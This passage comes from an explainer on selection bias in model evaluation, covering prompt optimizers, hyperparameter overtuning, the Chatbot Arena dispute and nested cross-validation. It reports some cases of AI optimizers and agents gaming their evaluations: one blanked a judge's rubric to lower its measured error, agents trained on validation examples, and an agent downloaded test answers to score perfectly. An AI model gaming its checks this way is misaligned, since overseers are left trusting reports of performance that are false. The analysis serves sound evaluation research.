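| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. The larger set made the scores much more accurate on every task, although the reduction in error on Banking77 was just short of statistical significance. The larger set clearly improved the final instruction only on TREC.

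The overstatement grew as the loop continued. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points relative to the starting instruction in the first three generations and 13.6 points in the last ten. In separate runs that scored every candidate on held-out items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. Between 4% and 39% of later rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task, so most of the rewrites the loop could accept were harmful.

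Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction, and evaluated two published prompt optimizers. GEPA has a model analyze failures and write new instructions, then returns the instruction with the best validation score. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed set of instructions, then searches among them. In the next table, the reported gain is the improvement on the selection set. GEPA's figures are for 2,250 scoring calls.

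| System and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B loop, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B loop, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

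A small selection set badly distorted GEPA's reported gains but didn't clearly harm the programs it returned. With the same number of calls, GEPA could explore about 91 programs using 16 items and only 9 using 256, and the extra search seems to have made up for the less reliable choice. MIPROv2 had nearly the same instructions to choose from in both cases, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain, at 16 times the scoring cost. (These figures concern the scores the optimizers use internally. The paper that introduced GEPA reports results on separate test sets.)

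A search that can read the test cases can overfit to them more directly. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), agents wrote signal-processing programs with or without access to the evaluator's code and fixed test cases. Access raised the average score by 0.093 on the original cases but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signal and noise, so most of the average gain was specific to the original cases. One of the three methods kept a gain of 0.066 on the new cases, while the other two did slightly worse there than without access.

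### Stricter rules and lock-in

A stricter rule should help a loop that accepts too many lucky changes. Hu and Tang tested a calibrated rule that used a pilot study to estimate how good or bad rewrites usually are, and accepted a rewrite only if its expected true gain was positive. When they replayed single decisions using 16 new items each time, this rule did 0.77 points better per decision than greedy acceptance, mainly because it accepted 8% of rewrites instead of 44%.

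The calibrated rule's advantage disappeared over whole runs with a reused set. With 16 items, it finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above. Choosing a rewrite on half of the items and confirming it on the other half finished 1.6 points below. Neither difference was significant. A standard significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on TREC for the two models, because with 16 items it almost never accepted a rewrite.

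One possible reason is what Hu and Tang call lock-in. The instruction currently in use usually won partly by luck. When the loop reuses the same items, that instruction keeps its lucky score, and any replacement has to beat that score.

In the running example, the winning checkpoint's score is about 3.3 points too high. Suppose the developer then trains a checkpoint that is truly 2 points better, with independent noise of 2 points in its score. The new checkpoint would beat the old winner's recorded score only about a quarter of the time. If the developer scored both on new items, the new checkpoint would win about three quarters of the time.

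Lock-in is weaker if successors share the incumbent's luck, as a small rewrite may when it gets the same items right. Lock-in can also be useful, because a higher bar keeps out harmful changes as well as good ones. Accepting any change that scores higher on reused items may therefore already be fairly cautious, so a stricter rule would have less to improve.

The evidence for lock-in is suggestive. With 16 items, the measured gains of changes accepted against an already selected incumbent were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in a model that assumes new items each time. In the runs with held-out scores for every candidate, 16% of late rewrites scored higher than the incumbent on held-out items, but only 1.7% did so on the selection set. But most of those missed improvements were under 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from measurement error.

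Drawing new items for every generation would remove lock-in, but it didn't help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, a TREC loop with 64 items and three seeds. The loop accepted twice as many changes, a larger share of them were harmful, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three seeds are too few for strong evidence, but the result is consistent with most proposals being bad and each new draw giving them another chance to score well by luck.

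### Estimating a loop's real gain

A developer can correct the reported gain even if no rule improves the search. Hu and Tang used runs with several acceptance rules to compare the gain reported by the loop with two alternatives, shrinkage and an audit. Shrinkage reduces each accepted rewrite's lead over the others in its generation. The audit scores only the starting instruction and a late incumbent, on 64 items that the loop never used for selection. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, and all figures are in percentage points.

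| Estimate of the gain | Average error, 16 items | Typical error, 16 items | Average error, 256 items | Typical error, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own report | +10.8 | 15.5 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
| Shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| 64-item audit | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |

Shrinkage needs no extra scoring and nearly removes the average error, but it corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other two tasks. It compares candidates with one another, so it can't detect an error that raises all their scores together. Reusing a set produces such errors.

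The audit takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items uses to choose. The audit is unbiased, but its typical error of 5.7 points is nearly as large as the average true gain in these runs, 6.2 points. With 256 selection items, the loop's own report was biased upward but still usually closer to the truth than the audit, because it used four times as many items.

### New items, same judge

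Hu and Tang scored answers by fixed rules, so the overstatement they measured came from reusing items. A loop that uses a language-model judge also reuses the judge, and switching to new prompts doesn't change the judge's preferences.

Suppose a rewrite makes answers longer, which lowers their true quality by half a point, but the judge adds 1 point for the length. The measured gain is half a point, and it will also appear on a large enough set of new prompts. After ten such rewrites, the score has risen by 5 points while true quality has fallen by 5. The Ladder and Thresholdout don't prevent this, because they keep a published score close to the judge's average verdict over all prompts, and that average is wrong.

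Asking the same judge again doesn't help either. *Reels-RSI* (2026) describes a loop that improves a system for making explainer videos. In one round, the judge preferred the new version by 11 votes to 1. In each of three repeats, the same judge favoured the new version on all eight topics. But further checks showed that the judge tended to prefer whichever video came second, and found no statistically supported evidence that the new version was better.

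A search can also exploit a flaw in the software around the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimizer that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software recorded a 3 for everything. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimizer kept the change. The empty rubric would probably have reduced the error on new code samples too, because a constant 3 was close to the average rating.

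These are individual cases, and few experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure judge reuse directly. A full test would score the final candidates on old and new items, using both the old judge and a new one. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) proposes something similar for robots and self-driving systems that retrain themselves. It uses the retraining loop's own judge and a sealed judge, whose data and settings stay hidden from the training process. Because the two judges use different data, a gap between their verdicts can reflect both item reuse and judge reuse.

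*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) comes closer to isolating the judge's effect. The researchers scored an optimized prompt on 12 held-out tasks, first with judges from the model family used during optimization and then with a judge from another family. The gain was 0.069 with the first judges and 0.129 with the new one. It should have shrunk if the optimizer had mainly exploited the first judges' preferences, so the result is evidence against a large effect of this kind in that system, though 12 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate one.

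*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) also reports that its prompts still scored higher than a rival method's when judges from several model families replaced the original judge. But the original judge had guided both methods, so both could have exploited it to a similar degree. The comparison doesn't show how much either method improved on its starting prompt.

There is some evidence that optimizers fit prompts to the habits of a particular judge. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) optimized prompts for legal questions against either a strict or a lenient judge, then tested them with the other judge. Prompts tuned for the lenient judge transferred better to the strict judge than strict-tuned prompts did to the lenient one. Sometimes they even scored higher with the strict judge than the prompts tuned for it. Optimizing for the strict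 judge had produced narrow, case-specific instructions.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns against using the same judge to drive updates and to report results. A second judge helps most when its errors differ from the first one's.

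## How much selection misleads in practice

The examples so far mostly used assumed values for how noisy the scores are and how much the candidates differ. To measure how much selection misleads in practice, researchers need two scores for each candidate, one used to choose and one from data not used in the choice. Hyperparameter searches supply many such pairs, because small models take so little compute that researchers can train thousands of them.

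### Searches that end worse than they began

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven published collections of searches that tried settings at random or from a fixed grid. The collections record validation and test performance for every setting, which let Schneider and colleagues see which setting had the best validation score so far at each point in a search and how well it did on the test data.

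Meta-overfitting is the amount by which the leading setting's validation score overstates its test performance. Overtuning compares the test performance of the current leader with that of earlier leaders in the same search. It is positive when an earlier leader performed better on the test set but was dropped because a later setting had a better validation score.

Suppose three settings lead a search in turn, with validation accuracies of 70%, 73% and 74% and true accuracies of 70%, 72% and 71%. The final setting's validation accuracy overstates its true accuracy by 3 points. The overtuning is 1 point, because the second setting's true accuracy was 1 point higher than the final one's. If the search also tried a setting with a true accuracy of 73% that never scored high enough to lead, the selection regret is 2 points. Overtuning can't exceed regret, because it compares the final setting only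 with settings that led, while regret compares it with every setting tried.

To compare searches, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest true improvement that any leader made over the first setting tried. In the example the ratio is 1/2, so the search lost half of its largest true improvement. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the first setting.

About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% had an overtuning value below 0.1. In about 10%, the value was above 1, which means tuning left the developer worse off than not tuning.

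These shares leave out about 38.5% of the searches, in which no leader improved on the first setting by at least 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy). Dividing by such small improvements would give meaningless ratios. But the analysis also drops searches in which the first setting was truly the best, where any switch away from it was a loss. The share of all searches that end worse than they began could therefore be lower or higher than 10%.

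One collection showed almost no overtuning, but in two others more than half of the searches overtuned, and more than 15% ended with a setting worse than the first one tried.

To find out what makes overtuning worse, Schneider and colleagues analyzed 14,400 random searches from one collection, each with 500 settings. Longer searches overtuned more often, though the effect levelled off. Flexible learning methods were more prone to overtuning than simple ones. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for a linear model. Larger datasets and cross-validation reduced overtuning.

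The table gives their fitted statistical models' estimates for CatBoost tuned for accuracy, in percentage points. The estimates are rough because the models add up a separate effect for each factor.

| Data and scoring method | Overstatement | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|
| 500 examples, 100 of them held back for scoring | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 500 examples, five rounds of 5-fold cross-validation | 2.3 | 1.0 |
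| 5,000 examples, 1,000 of them held back for scoring | 2.5 | 0.7 |

The larger dataset also gives every setting more training data, so better scoring may not explain all of the improvement in the last row.

Overstatement and regret can move in opposite directions. Some searches drew a new split into training and validation data for each setting. When these searches used a single validation set and ROC AUC, which runs from 0 to 1, the new splits increased overstatement by 0.055 but reduced regret by 0.006. One explanation is that the search no longer depends on a single split that may be unrepresentative. This seems to be an exception to the usual advantage of scoring every candidate on the same items. Across all the scoring methods and measures, new splits made overtuning slightly worse.

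### The lucky pick and the adaptive search

Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured adaptive overfitting separately from the overstatement caused by picking the top score. They compared random search, which ignores earlier scores, with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to earlier scores and proposes settings that look promising. They ran each method 100 times on each of 64 datasets, trying 250 settings per run.

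To isolate the adaptive effect, they averaged how much the validation score overstated the performance of the setting proposed at each step, whether or not that setting ever became the best so far. These settings were not chosen for their own scores, so under random search the average should be close to zero at every step. If the average rises as the search goes on, the search is moving towards settings that happen to suit the validation set.

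On the Adult dataset, with 500 validation examples, the last settings that Bayesian optimization proposed scored about 0.8 points too high on average, and the setting it finally chose scored 2.2 points too high. Adaptive search therefore accounts for perhaps a third of the overstatement in this case, and picking the top score accounts for most of the rest.

The score of Bayesian optimization's final choice was too high by an average of 3.3 points on the 29 datasets with two classes and 2.9 points on the 19 with more than two. The adaptive effect was statistically significant on 41 of these 48 datasets, but on only 3 of the 16 where the task was to predict a number.

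A larger validation set reduced the overstatement of the winner's score by a larger proportion for random search than for Bayesian optimization. With 100 validation examples, the overstatement under Bayesian optimization was 1.1 times that under random search, and with 5,000 it was 3.3 times. Some of this difference may still come from ordinary selection, because Bayesian optimization proposes many good settings of similar quality, so luck plays a larger part in which one scores highest.

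Despite this, Schröder and colleagues found that Bayesian optimization chose better settings than random search. Schneider and colleagues tested two versions of Bayesian optimization. Both overtuned slightly more often than random search but by smaller amounts, and one clearly reduced selection regret. A developer can therefore reasonably use adaptive search to choose a setting while distrusting the score it reports.

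### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from the results of pairwise contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies tested many unreleased models privately and then published a rating only for the one they released. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.)

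They also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap. The intervals extend about 21 points either side, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. The ratings of two identical models with independent errors of that size would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a company that publishes only the higher rating still benefits from the noise. With this much noise, the higher of two identical models' ratings would be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 would be about 22 points too high.

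LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, estimates the effect at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula for equally good candidates, this corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points, less than half that of the identical copies. The estimates of 22 and 11 points therefore differ mainly in the assumed precision of each rating.

Singh and colleagues also present a simulation with larger gains, but they describe it inconsistently. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how widely the simulated models vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. The simulated variants also differ in true skill, so some of the gain would be real.

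LMArena's main defence is that voting continues after release. The new votes played no part in choosing the model, so the excess in its score shrinks as they accumulate. If the old votes still count, 3,000 new ones would halve the excess.

However, new votes can't remove a bias in voters' preferences. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the leaderboard. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard doesn't represent the votes of real visitors, because it has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language-model judge. The experiment also concerns training rather than selection, but it suggests that a model can get better at Arena-style prompts without getting much better elsewhere. Choosing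 among 27 variants by their ratings could favour such a model.

In an earlier reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the released model. Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed by the reply and objected that this policy lets companies pick their best result and withhold the rest. LMArena has since said that if a company tested more than 10 models in parallel, it will mark the rating as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. A company that tests exactly 10 equally good variants would avoid the label and still get about three quarters of the excess score it would get from testing 27.

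### Old benchmarks that held up

Researchers have tuned models on the same benchmarks for years, which should have made those benchmarks useless if reuse always caused severe overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether this had happened to two popular image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then scored many existing models on them.

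Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on a new ImageNet test set and by 3 to 15 points on a new CIFAR-10 test set. The better and generally later models lost slightly less than the earlier ones, which suggests that tuning to the old test sets didn't cause the drop, since researchers had had longer to tune the later models. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

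Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the new images, they got almost exactly the original ImageNet accuracies. The experiment can't rule out that the original accuracies were overstated equally for all models, but it is strong evidence that the overstatement didn't grow with years of tuning.

The order of the models also barely changed between the old and new ImageNet sets, which is more likely when accuracies range from about 20% to over 80%. The order was less stable near the top. The first-placed model on the old set led the fourth by 0.4 points. On the new set both scored 72.2%, and the former fourth-placed model came first.

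Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in 120 Kaggle competitions. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test set during the competition, but the final ranking depends on a private part, and they don't see their scores on it until the end. In most of these competitions the split is random, so harder images or a change of source can't explain a gap between the public and private scores.

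In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was less than 2 points, and either score was about as likely to be the higher one. The five competitions with larger gaps had very small test sets (one had only 90 public test examples) or a split that wasn't truly random. Among the top 10% of submissions, Roelofs and colleagues found some signs of overfitting, about 1 point, in the most popular competitions. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

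The size of the test sets helps explain these results. The competition with the most submissions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. If all the submissions had been fixed in advance, there would be a 95% chance that every public score was within 0.5 points of its true value. Entrants who adapt their submissions to the scores can exceed that limit, but they have little noise to exploit. However, the averages cover thousands of submissions, so the winner's score could be overstated by more than the average.

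### Recipes that fit into 32 tokens

Test size may not be the only reason that reuse does so little harm. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) propose in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that successful training recipes are short. A recipe that specifies a larger network, a different optimiser and a longer schedule has little room for details that suit only one validation set.

Their theorem assumes that someone fixes a list of M possible descriptions before seeing the validation data, along with a procedure that turns each description into a model without using that data. The previous section's limit for fixed candidates then applies with k = M, however adaptively a search chose among the descriptions.

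To see how short the descriptions could be, Bertran and colleagues used AI agents based on Claude in three roles. An explorer trained models on one of eight tasks and used validation scores to improve them. A compressor then summarised the explorer's method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A new agent, the reproducer, tried to build an equally good model from this summary and the training data. It never saw the validation set or the explorer's code or notes.

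They repeated this for 41 checkpoints, each a model that set a new validation record. The reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, on 38 of them. Without a summary, it only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the 32-token summary contained useful information.

The theorem guarantees much less than these results suggest. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, its limit for a 32-token summary is about 20 points, and it applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. A tolerance of 5% is 4.5 points for a model with 90% accuracy, which is more than the average overstatement that Schröder and colleagues measured. The direct comparison is more convincing, because the explorer's scores on the validation set and on a separate held-out set stayed close on all eight tasks.

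In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten the record. This one-bit feedback is similar to the Ladder but stricter. Agents that received it did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores. The limits are also much tighter, because the possible histories are few enough to count. If the seventh record comes within 50 attempts, there are about 14 million possible patterns of records, and the limit with 5,000 examples is 4.7 points. A sharper formula for classification tasks gave limits between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the observed gaps were 1.9 points or less.

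Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the agents to maximise validation performance by any means and gave them the validation examples. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. The agents had often trained on the validation examples, which goes well beyond choosing by score. Because the instructions, the access and sometimes the data changed together, the experiment doesn't show what the instructions alone would have done.

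The false gains were lost in compression. Even with 128 tokens, the reproducer failed to match the explorer on each of the 38 overfitted checkpoints, but on only 6 of the other 64. A developer who suspects an agent of exploiting its validation set could use this test, at least when the overfitting is this blatant.

### The dispute over AI research agents

Agents that build machine learning models choose among many candidates they produce. The benchmark MLE-bench tests these agents on past Kaggle competitions and checks whether their results would have won a medal. In experiments with a system called AIRA-dojo, agents submitted the solution with the highest validation score. Choosing from the same solutions by test score would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Over a 24-hour run, the medal rate implied by one agent's validation scores kept climbing while its actual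 medal rate levelled off.

This comparison exaggerates what better selection could achieve, which can make overfitting look more severe than it is. The ideal choice was based on the same test scores that decided the medals, so it benefited from any luck in the test set, an advantage no real selection method could have.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, argue that the earlier problem was evaluation noise rather than agents truly overfitting to their data. In the older set-up, agents split the data themselves, wrote their own scoring code and reported their own results. Solutions could therefore be scored on different splits, and a lucky split or a bug could rank a poor solution first. One bug gave perfect validation scores whatever the data, which ruined the rest of the search.

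The AIRA2 system handles scoring outside the agents' control. It splits the labelled data once and uses the same split throughout:

- Agents train on 80% of the data.
- The system scores each solution on another 10%, the search set, and tells the agents the score but not the labels.
- After the search ends, the system chooses the final solution by its score on the last 10%, which neither the agents nor the search has used.

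Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this protocol by running the system with and without it on 30 competitions. The table shows the average percentile rank on the leaderboards, where 100 is first place.

| Hours of search | With the protocol | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives smaller differences, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Each average has a standard error of around 4 points, so the benefit is clear either way. Performance kept improving through 72 hours with the protocol but stopped improving after the first day without it.

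The most informative comparison is between the two ways of picking the final solution. Choosing by the untouched 10% made only a marginal difference, whereas it should have given clearly better results if the search had overfitted to the search set. Choosing by test score would have added about 4 percentile points at 24 hours, but that figure partly reflects luck in the test set.

This is good evidence that adaptive overfitting was small in AIRA2, but it doesn't show that selection was harmless in the older system. Picking a solution because it had a lucky split is the optimizer's curse, so noise and selection are parts of the same explanation. The ablation also changed several things at once, including who did the scoring, who could see the labels and whether all solutions shared one split, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from less noise and how much from preventing bugs and cheating.

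### When the effects are large

The size of the selection set explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Schröder and colleagues, who had 500 or fewer validation examples on many datasets, found average overstatements of about 3 points. Bertran and colleagues' agents had at least 5,000 examples. For a model with 72% accuracy, going from 500 to 5,000 examples reduces the standard error from 2 points to 0.6.

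The effect of true variation between candidates is less obvious. The table applies the normal model to 20 candidates with independent noise of 2 points and different amounts of true variation. All figures are in percentage points.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Overstatement | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The selected candidate's score is most inflated when the candidates are nearly identical, but regret is highest when their true differences are slightly smaller than the noise. Checkpoints from one run can easily differ by that amount, whereas the image models that Recht and colleagues compared mostly differed by much more.

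Access to labels can mislead far more than either, even with a large test set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks, where it beat the best published results on 11. When they audited the code by hand, they found problems with 5 of those 11, including direct use of test answers and models that had probably seen the test data. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the answers from a public repository, built a lookup table and scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a previous best of 0.78.

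## Separating the data used to choose from the data used to report

A developer who has picked the best of 20 checkpoints can score that checkpoint again on items that weren't used to choose it. The luck that helped it win came from the old items, so with an unbiased evaluator the new score is right on average.

### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

In the running example, the winner's score is 3.3 points too high on average. Scoring the winner once on 500 new items removes this overstatement and reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from 3.6 points to 2.0. But the winner's true lead over the average checkpoint is only 0.8 points, and a standard error of 2 points is too large to confirm it. Reducing the standard error to 0.4 points, half the lead, would take 12,500 new items. The developer could instead compare the winner with the model already in use on the same new items.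 If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, a comparison with the same standard error takes 6,250 items.

Scoring the winner on new items takes few extra answers, because the other candidates don't have to answer them. Choosing among 20 candidates on 500 items takes 20 × 500 = 10,000 answers, and reporting the winner's score on 500 new items takes 500 more. Setting items aside for reporting is mainly a problem when labelled items are scarce, because the developer can't also use those items to choose. The table shows four ways to divide 1,000 items, with averages in percentage points.

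| Items for choosing | Items for reporting | Winner's true lead | Overstatement in the report | Typical error of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none (report the winning score) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 800 | 200 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

Holding out 200 items for reporting lowers quality by only 0.1 points, but the score reported from them is less accurate than the inflated winning score would have been. The 64-item audit of self-improving prompts had a similar weakness.

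A held-out set also stops giving an unbiased score if it is reused to choose a checkpoint. Suppose the developer dislikes the winner's new score, tries the runner-up on the same items and reports the higher of the two. If the two checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the reported score is 1.1 points too high on average.

### Nested cross-validation

A developer with few items can use each one both to choose a checkpoint and to report a score. With 20 finished checkpoints and 500 items, they can divide the items into five groups, choose a checkpoint on four groups and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each group has been held out once, then report the average of the five scores. This takes no new answers, because every checkpoint has already answered every item. The developer then releases the checkpoint with the highest score on all 500 items.

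The average is about 0.1 points too low because choosing on 400 items works slightly less well than choosing on 500. That error is small compared with 3.3 points, but the standard error is still at least about 2 points.

This shortcut works only if the scores did not influence the candidates. If the developer used the scores to tune settings, they have to rerun the whole search in each round without the held-out group. This is nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop tests the outcome.

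Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated datasets of 40 samples, 20 from each class, with 6,000 gene measurements per sample. None of the genes differed between the classes, so no classifier could have a true error rate below 50%. Yet the best setting of one classifier had a cross-validated error rate of 37.8% on average, and under 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. For the nested estimate, they set one sample aside, tuned the classifier on the other 39 and tested it on the sample they had set aside, repeating this for each of the 40 samples. The nested estimate averaged 54.2%. With another classifier, on data where ten genes did differ, the nested estimate was 35.3% and the true error rate was 32.0%.

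Removing one sample leaves 19 from its own class and 20 from the other, which tilts the classifier slightly towards the wrong answer. This is a more likely cause of the remaining pessimism than the one Varma and Simon give, which is training on 39 samples instead of 40. The smaller training set can't explain the 54.2%, because on data without real differences between the classes the true error rate is 50% however many samples there are.

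This nested procedure trains 400 classifiers for each setting (40 outer rounds with 10 inner rounds each), compared with 10 for ordinary tuning. That much training is practical for small classifiers but rarely for language models.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that choosing settings is part of fitting a model, so researchers should repeat that choice for every new sample of data. They also argue that researchers should compare each learning algorithm together with its method of choosing settings, since comparing algorithms alone makes little sense.

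Their simulations also show a problem that nested cross-validation can't fix. They tuned a classifier on 1,000 simulated datasets of 64 examples each. On average, the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 tuning steps and then slowly rose, while the cross-validation error kept falling. An outer loop would have revealed the rise, but the developer would still have had an over-tuned model, so stopping the search earlier would have helped more.

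A nested estimate also differs from a held-out score because, as *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains, a cross-validated error rate describes the algorithm that builds the model, not one specific model. If five outer rounds pick five different checkpoints, their average score measures how well the selection procedure works, but not whether the checkpoint the developer releases was a lucky or an unlucky pick. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces nested cross-validation to the statistician Stone, who pointed out that selecting a model and assessing it require different forms of cross-validation.

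### Re-measuring a shortlist

The developer can also use new items to improve the choice. Suppose they can collect 10,000 answers, as in the running example. They first score the 20 checkpoints on 250 items each, then score the top five on 1,000 new items each and choose the one with the highest score over all 1,250 items. Under the normal model, the winner's true lead averages about 1.0 points, compared with 0.8 for scoring all 20 on 500 items. The first stage eliminates the truly best checkpoint in roughly half of such searches, but the second stage compares the remaining five accurately enough to make up for this.

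The winner's score on the 1,000 new items is still about 1.3 points too high, because the developer used those items to choose among the five. To get an unbiased score for this checkpoint, the developer would need a third set of items.

### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN that uses one pool of items both to choose from a shortlist and to report on it. It is meant for systems that search automatically for better prompts or programs. The search runs on its own items and leaves a fixed shortlist. The developer then takes a separate pool of items and follows four steps:

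1. Split the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score every shortlisted prompt on the first half, and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
3. Average the prompts' scores on the second half, using those weights.
4. Repeat this with new random splits (ten in the experiments) and average the results.

A prompt with score s gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), so a smaller τ concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring prompts. The result is the expected score when one prompt is picked at random with these weights as probabilities. It therefore describes a procedure for tuning and deploying rather than a single winning prompt. Ideally, such an estimate would cover the whole procedure, including a new search on new data. SIREN doesn't repeat the search, so its guarantee covers only the choice from the one shortlist the search produced.

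For the confidence interval, SIREN calculates how much each item contributed to the estimate, both through the second-half scores and through its effect on the weights. It then randomly reweights these contributions 2,000 times to see how much the estimate would vary with a different set of items. This form of bootstrap requires no new answers.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the intervals approach their stated coverage as the pool grows. The proof requires items drawn independently from one population, a shortlist fixed without using the pool, and weights that change smoothly with the scores. Taking the top scorer violates the smoothness condition, because a single answer can change the winner. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, coverage of the 95% intervals fell to 89.8% with the top scorer but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with smooth weights.

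The clearest evidence for SIREN comes from a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 items. The top score was 4.3 points too high on average, and the conventional 95% interval around it contained the true value only 49.3% of the time. SIREN's interval contained it 94.4% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They used 11 open models, two search methods and four search budgets for each subject, which made 176 combinations, and computed a reference value for each combination. On average, the top score was between 1.0 and 3.1 points above the reference, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. The top score led to the same conclusion as the reference about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 109 of the 176 cases, and SIREN's estimate did so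 in 167.

These numbers make SIREN look too good, because the reference is SIREN's own calculation repeated over 100,000 splits of the same answers. SIREN was almost bound to come close to it. The experiments also set τ to 1 while scores range from 0 to 1, so a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%. This makes the reference close to a plain average of the shortlist, and much of the top prompt's apparent overstatement could be a real lead over the other prompts.

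Zhang and colleagues partly address this by also comparing each method with a target based on its own way of choosing. The average error was then 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about the default prompt in 165 cases. But this comparison treats the observed questions as the whole population, so it ignores any luck in which questions the pool contained and makes the top score look more accurate than it is.

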